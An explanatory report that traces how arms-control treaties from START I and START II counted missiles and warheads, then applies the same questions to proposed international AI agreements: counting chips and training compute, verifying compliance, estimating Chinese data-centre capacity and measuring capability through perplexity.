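The confidential reports were a compromise. The United States had wanted the public declarations to include the shorter-range missiles, because they could threaten American coastal targets and only the Soviet Union had them. One of these was the missile on the *Slava* whose warhead the Americans had measured. It had a range of 300 nautical miles (about 555 kilometres), so the main limit did not cover it.

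There were no inspections. Both sides promised to keep looking for effective ways to verify the numbers, but by the time of the analysis they had found none and were not holding talks on the subject.

These declarations were politically rather than legally binding. International law gives the other party a right to enforce a legal obligation, but it has no rules on compliance, changes or withdrawal for a political one, which a government can abandon without legal penalty. Until it does, it is bound by its word, and a breach would bring "an appropriate political response". American law allowed the government to accept an obligation to limit its arms only through a treaty or an act of Congress. Because the declarations did not legally oblige the United States, the Senate received them for information and did not have to approve them.

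The ceiling of 880 barely constrained the United States, which neither had nor planned to have that many missiles. The five-year forecasts were probably more useful, because each navy would learn what the other intended, and a secret build-up would be a clear breach of faith. But a political response would require evidence of a breach, and the two sides had not agreed on a way to get it.

### Zero missiles at sea

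Two months later, on 27 September 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, including the nuclear Tomahawks. Gorbachev made a similar pledge in early October, and both sides carried out the withdrawals over the next two years or so. The first annual declarations were not due until START I entered into force in December 1994, and by then the number to declare should have been zero.

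Cochran had suggested something close to this in 1989 to General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Powell objected that keeping the weapons ashore did not fit the way the Navy operated, that reloading them in a crisis might alarm observers, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify the arrangement. All three objections still applied when Bush acted, but they presumably no longer mattered because his administration saw less need for the weapons at sea.

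The numbers remained uncertain after the withdrawals. The missiles went into storage, where either navy could retrieve them, and neither country gained a right to check the other's ships. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to eliminate the American missiles. Cochran wrote in 2011 that Russia had not deployed its own for 20 years but might still have some available.

The declarations were a good compromise for START I. They kept a dispute with no technical solution in sight from blocking large, verifiable cuts in other weapons, and they left both navies free to deploy conventional missiles. Moscow conceded more than Washington, because it gave up the legally binding limit it had wanted and accepted a number it could not check. It could accept this while 880 missiles equalled only about 15 percent of the 6,000 warheads that START I allowed, but the same number would have equalled 57 percent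 of the 1,550 allowed under New START. *The Future of Russian-US Strategic Arms Reductions*, which summarizes a US–Russian meeting on a possible START III, includes the argument that sea-launched cruise missiles would threaten Russia's strategic forces as NATO expanded, and that any further cuts would have to take these missiles into account.

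## START II: counting by effect on stability

START I's overall limits counted each missile warhead as one, whether the missile was based in a silo or on a submarine. START II, which President Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin signed on 3 January 1993, banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead but allowed multiple-warhead missiles on submarines. The ban rested on an older idea that limits should be strictest for weapons that tempt the other side to strike first or that could carry out a first strike themselves.

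### The exchange ratio

An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo spends two warheads whatever the silo holds. The return depends on the missile inside.

| Warheads on the missile | Attacking warheads spent | Warheads destroyed | Destroyed per warhead spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (SS-18, MX) | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 (SS-19) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 (Minuteman III) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The table assumes that two warheads always destroy the silo. Bunn and Tsipis calculated a 72 percent chance for an attack on Minuteman. At that rate, two attacking warheads would destroy an average of 7.2 warheads if each missile carried ten, and 0.7 if each carried one. Attacking single-warhead missiles therefore uses up the attacker's force faster than the victim's.

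A ten-warhead missile in a silo is also a threat, because it can attack five silos if it is accurate enough. A missile on a submarine at sea is a poor target, but it can also threaten silos if it is accurate.

Cutting warheads does not necessarily improve these odds. In his 1983 *Time* essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger made this point about the START proposal Reagan had announced at Eureka College the year before. Under SALT II, about 5,000 Soviet land-based warheads would have faced 1,054 American launchers, or 4.7 for each. Reagan's proposal would have cut the warheads to 2,500 but left at most 400 American launchers, or 6.3 for each.

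Kissinger proposed phasing out land-based MIRVs, with both sides dismantling the remaining ones from 1990. The United States would deploy enough single-warhead missiles for some to survive the largest possible Soviet attack. The Time essay pointed out that the Soviet Union could hold down the American number by cutting its own warheads. Ten years earlier, Kissinger had defended Nixon's refusal to limit American MIRVs.

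### The build-down of 1983

In January 1983 Senator William Cohen proposed in *The Washington Post* that each side retire two older, "less stabilizing" weapons for every new one it deployed. In April he and Senators Sam Nunn and Charles Percy urged Reagan to adopt this "build-down". In their letter, which the Office of the Historian quotes, they applied the rule to warheads. They also wanted the small single-warhead missile that the Scowcroft Commission had recommended.

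Cohen's rule charged for new weapons rather than dangerous ones. A new warhead on a submarine would cost two old warheads, the same as a new warhead on an MX in a silo. The Pentagon's objection was that the United States had more old weapons to replace. Lehman, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear Forces*, attached a calculation of the effects:

- The 1,080 air-launched cruise missiles planned by 1984 would require the Air Force to retire 2,160 of its 2,212 other bomber weapons.
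- Six new Trident submarines, with 1,152 warheads, would require the Navy to retire 2,304 warheads, or 15 Poseidon submarines.
- If the rule applied to delivery vehicles, the American total could fall from 2,273 to 1,443, while the Soviet Union, which had already modernized, could stay at about 2,400.

The first two results depend on matching each new weapon with old ones of the same kind, but Cohen's formula did not require such a match. The United States could have retired Minuteman warheads to make room for submarine warheads, which would have made its force harder to destroy.

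The administration needed a build-down proposal to win votes in Congress for its new weapons, including the MX. In September, Clark sent Reagan a paper recommending a simpler version (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)*). Both sides would start at 8,800 missile warheads and cut about 440 a year, or 5 percent, until each had 5,000. The starting figure came from counting every missile as if it carried the most warheads its type had carried in tests. The actual numbers were about 7,300 American and 7,900 Soviet warheads, so officials expected critics to say that the United States was offering to retire 1,500 warheads that did not exist.

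They wanted to avoid any ratio between new and old warheads because it would require a definition of "modernization" that both sides could verify. For example, American officials called the SS-25, which the Soviet Union was then developing, a new missile, while Soviet officials called it a modified SS-13. Under a build-down, this classification would have determined whether the Soviet Union had to retire other warheads to deploy it.

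Reagan adopted ratios anyway. His directive of 4 October, the White House's *U.S. Approach to START Negotiations* (1983), set out these terms for discussion:

- For each new warhead on a MIRVed ICBM, a country would retire two existing warheads.
- For every two new warheads on submarine missiles, it would retire three.
- It would cut its missile warheads by 5 percent a year if that produced a larger reduction than the ratios did.
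- A parallel rule would reduce the number of bombers, without counting their weapons.

Reagan told the public that day that the build-down would "encourage stabilizing systems", according to the Reagan Library (1983). The ratios encouraged them only mildly. Deploying 1,000 new warheads on a hundred MX missiles would have required removing 2,000 old warheads, while deploying the same number on submarines would have required removing 1,500. The directive gave no ratio for single-warhead ICBMs, although it was meant to favour them. It also required officials to finish the definitions and verification rules before the United States formally proposed a detailed provision.

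The Soviet delegation showed little interest. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)* relays a report from Rowny, by then the chief American negotiator, that the Soviets had "marked time". They wanted one total for all nuclear weapons, including those on bombers. Rowny answered that a bomb on a slow aircraft was in no way equal to a warhead on an SS-18. The United States was much stronger in bombers, so this distinction served its interests as well as stability.

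The round ended on 8 December with no date set for the next. Time's *Now it's START That's Stopping* reports that the chief Soviet negotiator, Victor Karpov, said a changed strategic situation required his government to review the issues. The Harvard Crimson's *Retired Army General Says That Soviets* reports that Rowny, in a 1984 speech at Harvard, said the main cause was the arrival of new American missiles in Europe, though he thought the build-down had also confused the Soviets and made them wary.

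### Weighting formulas

Other analysts tried to assign each missile a weight. Warner, Kent and DeValk (1985), in *Key Issues for the Strategic Offensive Force Reduction Portion*, describe two formulas:

- Strategic weapon stations = the larger of the most warheads tested on the missile and its throw-weight in kilograms divided by 400, or by 500 for a single-warhead missile
- Combined rating = warheads + throw-weight divided by 500

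The table gives their results for the SS-18 and Poseidon, and results for the MX calculated with the same formulas, using the missile's throw-weight in the START data.

| Missile | Throw-weight (kg) | Warheads | Weapon stations | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 7,600 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| Poseidon | 1,500 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| MX | 3,950 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

Under the "double builddown" plan, each side could have up to 5,000 missile warheads and 8,500 weapon stations. A B-52 with cruise missiles would use 20 stations, and a B-52 without them would use 8. Warner and colleagues estimated that the United States could keep 275 bombers and 1.4 million kilograms of throw-weight, while the Soviet Union could keep about 50 bombers and 3.2 to 3.4 million kilograms. Each country could thus trade bombers for missiles under one ceiling.

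The formula also made the Soviet lead easier to negotiate over. The Soviet lead in missiles equalled 460 bombers with cruise missiles when measured by throw-weight alone, and 220 when measured in weapon stations. But many people in Washington considered the method too complicated.

Weighting missiles by how much they could carry was also a poor measure of stability, because it ignored where they were based. A Poseidon counted for more than an MX, although Poseidons at sea were safe from attack and an MX in a silo gave the other side a reason to strike first.

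Another plan, by Harold Brown and Lynn Davis, counted each bomber weapon as half a missile warhead because no treaty limited air defences. A country with 5,000 missile warheads and 3,000 bomber weapons would have reached the plan's ceiling of 6,500. START I discounted bomber weapons for the same reason, and the discount was much larger for bombers that carried only bombs and short-range missiles.

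### What START II limited

START II banned MIRVed ICBMs, so it needed no exchange rate between their warheads and other warheads. In September 1991, Bush had proposed eliminating these missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Reducing Nuclear Arms* noted at the time that the Soviets had a large advantage in them. In June 1992, Bush and Yeltsin agreed to abolish them and to cut each arsenal to about a third of its existing size, according to Air Force Magazine (1992).

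The treaty text from Interkomitet sets the limits in two phases. The first was to end seven years after START I entered into force, which made the deadline December 2001.

| Attributed warheads | First phase | By January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,800–4,250 | 3,000–3,500 |
| On submarine missiles | 2,160 | 1,700–1,750 |
| On MIRVed ICBMs | 1,200 | 0 |
| On heavy ICBMs | 650 | 0 |

The final deadline would move forward to the end of 2000 if the two governments agreed on an assistance programme within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Russia would have to destroy its SS-18s or use them to launch objects into space.

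Several exceptions made the cuts cheaper. Russia could convert up to 90 SS-18 silos for smaller missiles in launch canisters no more than 2.5 metres across. Each side could also remove five warheads from each of 105 ICBMs of one existing type. This let Russia keep 105 SS-19s with one warhead each instead of six, as long as they stayed in silos that had held SS-19s when START I was signed. Neither country had to destroy the platforms that had held the removed warheads, which START I had sometimes required.

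START II's bomber rules were less favourable to stability than START I's. They dropped the discount and counted every nuclear weapon a bomber was equipped to carry, so a bomb on a B-2 counted the same as a warhead on a submarine. Each side could exempt up to 100 bombers by assigning them to conventional missions, provided they had never counted as cruise-missile carriers. It had to base them separately and store nuclear weapons at least 100 kilometres away. It could return them to nuclear missions on 90 days' notice, but could not then exempt them again.

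### Who gave up more

Air & Space Forces Magazine projected the forces that the two countries would have in 2003. The percentages compare them with the 1990 totals.

| | US warheads | Change since 1990 | Russian warheads | Change since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 500 | −80% | 800 | −88% |
| Submarine missiles | 1,680 | −71% | 1,744 | −38% |
| Bombers | 1,320 | −44% | 710 | −17% |
| Total | 3,500 | −67% | 3,254 | −68% |

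Russian critics objected that the ban applied to the core of their force but not to the core of the American one. ICBMs had carried 64 percent of Soviet warheads in 1990 and would carry about 25 percent under START II, while submarines would carry more than half. This shift improved stability only if the submarines were at sea. In the 1970s the Soviet navy had kept most of its missile submarines in port, where a submarine is an even better target than an SS-18 because it holds many missiles.

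Cost was another objection. Russia would have needed ten new single-warhead missiles to replace the warheads on one SS-18. To reach the projected 800 ICBMs with only 105 downloaded SS-19s, it would have needed 695 other single-warhead missiles. It had about 350 SS-25s in the mid-1990s, and in the late 1990s it deployed no more than about ten Topol-Ms, the SS-25's successor, each year. At that rate, building the rest would have taken more than 30 years. Russia could have accepted a smaller force, but the United States could still have kept 3,500 warheads.

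The critics also pointed out that the United States could reverse its cuts more easily than Russia could. It planned to keep 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each and 336 Trident IIs with five each. Putting back two warheads on each Minuteman and three on each Trident would add about 2,000 warheads. Russia could add only 525 by restoring its SS-19s, because it would have destroyed its other MIRVed ICBMs. The treaty prohibited putting warheads back, but either country could withdraw on six months' notice.

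The American replies were strongest on stability. Submarines at sea were not tempting targets, and the United States was halving its planned submarine warheads from the START I level and giving up the MX missile. The ratio of Soviet land-based warheads to American ICBM launchers would fall from 6.6 in 1990 to 1.6, below the two per silo needed to attack them all. Russia would also be safer. The projected 1,680 Trident warheads were just enough to aim two at each of 800 Russian ICBMs, but the attack would use 1,600 warheads to destroy at most 800, and Russia's mobile missiles would be hard to find.

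Supporters of the treaty had weaker answers on cost and on the warheads the United States could put back on its missiles. American aid could help Russia dismantle old weapons, but it would not pay for hundreds of new missiles. Supporters also argued that Russia would lose its SS-18s anyway because they were nearing the end of their service lives, but some were still in service in 2025.

### Why it never entered into force

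The US Senate approved START II in January 1996, over objections from conservatives. The Heritage Foundation's *Conditions for Ratifying START II* had argued that the Senate should withhold consent until the Clinton administration committed to a national missile defence, a plan in case the reductions broke down, continued nuclear testing and a clear targeting policy. The demand for missile defence conflicted with the concerns of the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament.

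Its members worried that American defences could stop what remained of a smaller Russian force after a first strike. The exchange ratio does not measure this danger. An attacker still uses two warheads to destroy one on a single-warhead missile, but it may accept that exchange if its defences can stop the few missiles that survive. The members therefore wanted assurance that the United States would keep to the ABM Treaty of 1972.

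In September 1996 the two governments tried to distinguish permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from prohibited defences. They agreed to allow interceptors with speeds up to 1.8 miles per second, provided neither side had tested them against targets faster than 3.1 miles per second or with ranges above 2,174 miles. They still disagreed about faster interceptors.

In 1997 the United States and Russia signed agreements on missile defence and a protocol that extended the final START II deadline to the end of 2007. The Duma postponed its vote on the treaty after American and British air strikes on Iraq in December 1998, and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 caused another delay. The Duma approved the treaty in April 2000, but the Russian ratification law made entry into force depend on the US Senate approving the 1997 protocol and missile-defence agreements, and the Senate never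 did.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

### MIRVed ICBMs in 2026

Neither the Moscow Treaty nor New START restored the ban. Russia now fields the Yars, which American analysts usually credit with up to four warheads, in silos and on mobile launchers. It has also been developing the Sarmat, a heavy missile to replace the SS-18, although a failed test in September 2024 apparently destroyed the launch silo. China was never a party to START II. Its MIRVed ICBMs include the silo-based DF-5B, with up to five warheads by American estimates, and the mobile DF-41, with about three. The exchange ratio matters most for the missiles in silos, because an attacker would have to find the mobile ones before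 striking them.

The United States now has one warhead on each Minuteman III, as it had planned under START II. According to von Hippel, the Obama administration chose this arrangement in 2010 to reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first". The decision was not permanent, and in 2024 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon for a plan to put additional warheads back on its ICBMs more quickly.

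## Counting AI chips and computing power

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have designed agreements to limit artificial intelligence (AI), usually with the United States and China as the main parties. Like the SALT negotiators, they had to choose what to count before they could set a limit, and most chose computing hardware or the computation it performs.

### The units

A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, often with many thousands of chips in one data centre. A treaty could therefore count the chips, the electric power supplied to them, or the operations used to train a model.

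Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in units of a standard chip, the H100 made by the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the usual method, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic) by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 comes to about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, to about 0.76.

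The size of a training run follows from the hardware:

Training operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. Ten thousand of them working at half that rate would take about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why hardware is attractive to people who design limits. AI chips are expensive and specialised, the most advanced models need thousands of them, and few companies make up the supply chain. Large data centres also need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. In this respect, chips and power resemble missile launchers. Training operations are more like the warheads on a missile, in that they are a better guide to the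 danger but can't be seen from outside.

### A cap on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want governments to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. That could take decades. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead an executive council and try to bring in nearly every other country. Training runs would fall into three classes:

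- Above 10^24 operations, the agreement would ban new training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval, and officials would monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, developers could do as they liked.

People could go on using existing models, but the cap is too low for developers to train some of them again. By the draft's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both over the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities.

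A separate rule would require owners to keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Officials would track new chips as factories produced them. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could show whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one.

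The two limits complement each other reasonably well. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak rate would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore complete a run that officials should have monitored, but would take a long time to complete one that the agreement bans. Someone who linked many such clusters could finish sooner.

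The 16-chip rule would work much like the ban on mobile ICBMs that the Americans proposed in SALT I. Inspectors who found a larger cluster outside a monitored site would have proof of a violation without knowing what the chips were doing. Tracking new chips resembles the American monitoring of missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory, but the quantities are far larger. According to *Data Insights*, a series by the AI research group Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of one family of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. These were equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s, enough for 125,000 clusters of 16. The SALT II data covered fewer than 5,000 launchers and bombers for both sides combined.

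The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, since developers could otherwise keep improving their models without exceeding the cap. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this restriction, because countries can't observe each other's ideas for better algorithms the way the US and the Soviet Union could observe the flight tests limited by SALT and START.

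### Checking what the chips did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how one government could check another's compliance, and leaves the limits themselves to negotiators. The scheme covers only large-scale computing, which the paper defines as thousands of AI chips running for several months. A government would declare which models, data and code it had used. The other side would then have to confirm that the declaration was accurate, that the known data centres had done nothing else, and that no hidden data centres existed.

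The scheme has six "layers" of verification, most of which could also catch what another layer missed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
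| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place | Analysts need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Those who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

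Inspectors would use the sensors to help check the owner's declarations. They would repeat part of a declared training run on a trusted computer to confirm that it produced the declared result. They would then add up the computing in all the declared runs and compare the total with the amount implied by the data centre's power use. A higher figure from the power use would indicate that the owner had left some computing undeclared.

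SALT II also relied on declared data backed by intelligence, and START I added inspections. But a START I inspector only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. An inspector of AI chips would have to establish what a chip had been doing for months without learning the model's secrets. The Black Sea experiment raised a similar problem, because a detector good enough to identify a warhead might also reveal its design.

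Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified and concluded that states could eventually become confident in such checks. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and until they make substantial progress, a determined government could probably get around the three technical layers. The three layers that depend on people are closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work. American negotiators in 1969 were in a better position because they already had satellites that could count silos.

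### Counting Chinese and American chips

Outside analysts have already tried to count a rival's AI hardware from space. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. Their estimate has four steps:

1. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs and worked out how much computing power it could support. Four buildings had enough for 286 megawatts. They left out another group of buildings with too little cooling for AI chips.
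2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour and the coloured blur that a turning fan leaves in a satellite image. Three of the four buildings were running.
3. They used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
4. They converted these to 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

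The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If a treaty had capped each site at 100,000, this method could not have shown whether Horinger complied. Part of the uncertainty is about how full the racks are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that chips fill about 76 percent of them, the reported rate for the district. START I avoided such estimates by counting every silo as full. A similar rule for data centres would be easier to check, but it would penalise a company for building ahead of its needs.

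The gap between the two countries also depends on the unit used to measure it. The second row of the table is based on the assumption that every chip in Colossus 2 is as fast as a B200. The last row is the product of two of Epoch AI's projections for 2028: an elevenfold Nvidia lead in the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and a ninefold Nvidia lead in computing power per gigabyte of that memory.

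| Comparison | Unit | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, 2026 | H100-equivalents | 14 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, 2026 | Chips | about 4 to 1 |
| Nvidia and Huawei output, 2028 | Memory | 11 to 1 |
| Nvidia and Huawei output, 2028 | Computing power | about 100 to 1 |

The United States leads on all of these measures, whereas in the missile comparisons of the 1970s each side led on some. That makes it easier to say who is ahead, but harder to agree on equal ceilings. China would take years to reach a ceiling set at the American level, and the United States would have to shut down most of its capacity to meet one set at the Chinese level.

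Each figure is also incomplete. The first two rows compare single sites, so they omit other data centres. Cottier and Bye think two others in China may match or slightly exceed Horinger. The last two rows compare companies, so they omit foreign chips in China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, nearly nine times the power that Horinger now uses for computing. Counting by owner can also mislead when another company uses the data centre. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as its user.

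Outsiders can estimate power more easily than they can count chips, but power is a poor substitute for a chip count. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, less than 60 percent of the existing buildings' computing power per megawatt.

These numbers go out of date quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months. In August 2024 the largest had 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is now about where the leading site was two years ago. The standard unit also misses part of the growth. In a recent year, total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, but the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times.

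### Doing more with fewer operations

Training operations are a useful unit only if models trained with similar numbers of them have similar abilities, and better training methods keep changing that relationship. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people overestimate how much computing the company's models need. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's Chinese report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that he credited many recent gains to better algorithms. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

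An earlier example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took fewer operations to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model.

The statement matters for existing law. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that California and New York both use 10^26 operations as a threshold for their rules on advanced models. It also reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, predicted that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish acknowledged that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the recommendation is harder to dismiss as self-serving.

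It also shows how little outsiders can tell about a training run. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, wrote in the same discussion that he had estimated one family of Claude models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks several of them were below 10^26, so his estimate was probably at least three times too high. Part of the difficulty is that the amount of work in an "operation" varies. Older chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A treaty would have to specify which kind of operation it counts.

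The first commenter on the forum called the figure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Nesov replied that whether the news was bad depended on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require, and added that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is less exposed to gains in training efficiency than the state laws are, because its cap is a hundred times lower. But Nesov guesses that the new methods of 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If that happened every year, a training run of 10^24 operations would produce what now takes 10^26 in a little over four years. The cap would then allow models it was meant to prevent, much as the SALT I ceiling on launchers allowed more warheads. Scher and colleagues expect this problem,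 so they would restrict research and let the parties change the thresholds.

Lowering the cap would make the hardware rule much more intrusive. Sixteen H100s need two years to perform 10^24 operations. With a cap of 10^23 operations and the same two-year margin, officials would have to monitor any group of more than one or two H100s, and groups that small are no easier to find than other office equipment.

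### How growth shortens the warning

Computing power also grows while an agreement is in force, which gives each side less time to respond if the other cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop developing more capable AI models, but companies keep installing chips to serve customers, and total computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of progress.

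If the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because much of its earlier progress came from copying, and once the leader stops, there is soon little left to copy. If the follower started the same cheating two years into the pause, it would catch up in 5.7 months.

A shorter warning time requires closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, the warning time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and the agreement then costs the two countries more than they gain from it. Verified safety research on both sides would extend the agreement to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the start.

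These dates matter for Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan summarises. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited clusters. The pause would last 60 months, nearly twice as long as the longest of Gan's three periods. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration rather than a forecast. They are based on computing power growing fourfold each year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured, and slower growth would lengthen the periods.

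A freeze on the total number of chips, like the 1972 freeze on launchers, would remove the cause of the problem, but it would also stop the growth of every other business that uses chips.

### A general-purpose industry

The main objection to treating chips like launchers is that chips have civilian uses, such as recommending videos, running cloud services and answering customers' questions. A missile silo has one purpose, so a country can give it up without harming its civilian economy. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably have access to less than half of the world's total. Google and Meta own about a third of the total, but their AI laboratories may use only about half of that share. A ceiling on chips would therefore mostly restrict companies and uses that no treaty needs to limit.

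Inspection would be more intrusive for the same reason. Soviet inspectors at an American missile base saw military equipment, whereas foreign inspectors in a commercial data centre might be close to the private data and trade secrets of thousands of customers. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify it can threaten a country's security. Gan's model includes the cost of monitoring but not this risk.

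Those who think hardware verification is feasible reply that a treaty can count chips without capping them. Scher and colleagues would let monitored data centres keep running existing models. Baker and colleagues would leave small-scale computing alone, and they expect some companies to benefit. The United States now bars exports of advanced chips to whole countries, and if it could check how buyers used them, Nvidia and others might be able to sell more.

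*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) applies the idea to companies. Each developer would log every hour of chip use and publish the share that went to research on making models more capable. In the paper's example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66 percent of its computing for this research, while one that is slowing down uses 20 percent for it and 51 percent to serve customers. The company that is slowing down could keep buying chips and selling services if it stayed at the lower research share.

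This is a good answer to the economic objection, but it depends on telling one use from another, and the line is not sharp. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and this may look the same on a power meter as serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and they propose extra audits that they think would limit the error to about 6 percent. At a site the size of Colossus 2, 6 percent is about 68,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 operations in 17 days.

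## Measuring AI capability directly

Chips and training operations indicate only indirectly what an AI model can do, and they become less reliable indicators as training methods improve. In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic debated whether to measure the models themselves instead and pause when they reached a certain level.

### Loss, perplexity and reinforcement learning

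Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Pretraining loss is a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the developer averages this over the whole test text:

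- Loss = average of −ln p
- Perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales. Loss is also called "log-perplexity".

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully and honestly, among other things. Pretraining loss describes the model before this stage, so it does not reflect what the model learns in it.

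### A limit based on loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. He acknowledged that publishing these results gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

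According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model at 0.76, and it would be about 50 percent for a model between 0.68 and 0.70.

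Nobody knows what those capabilities would be. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution rather than a threshold that researchers know is dangerous to cross.

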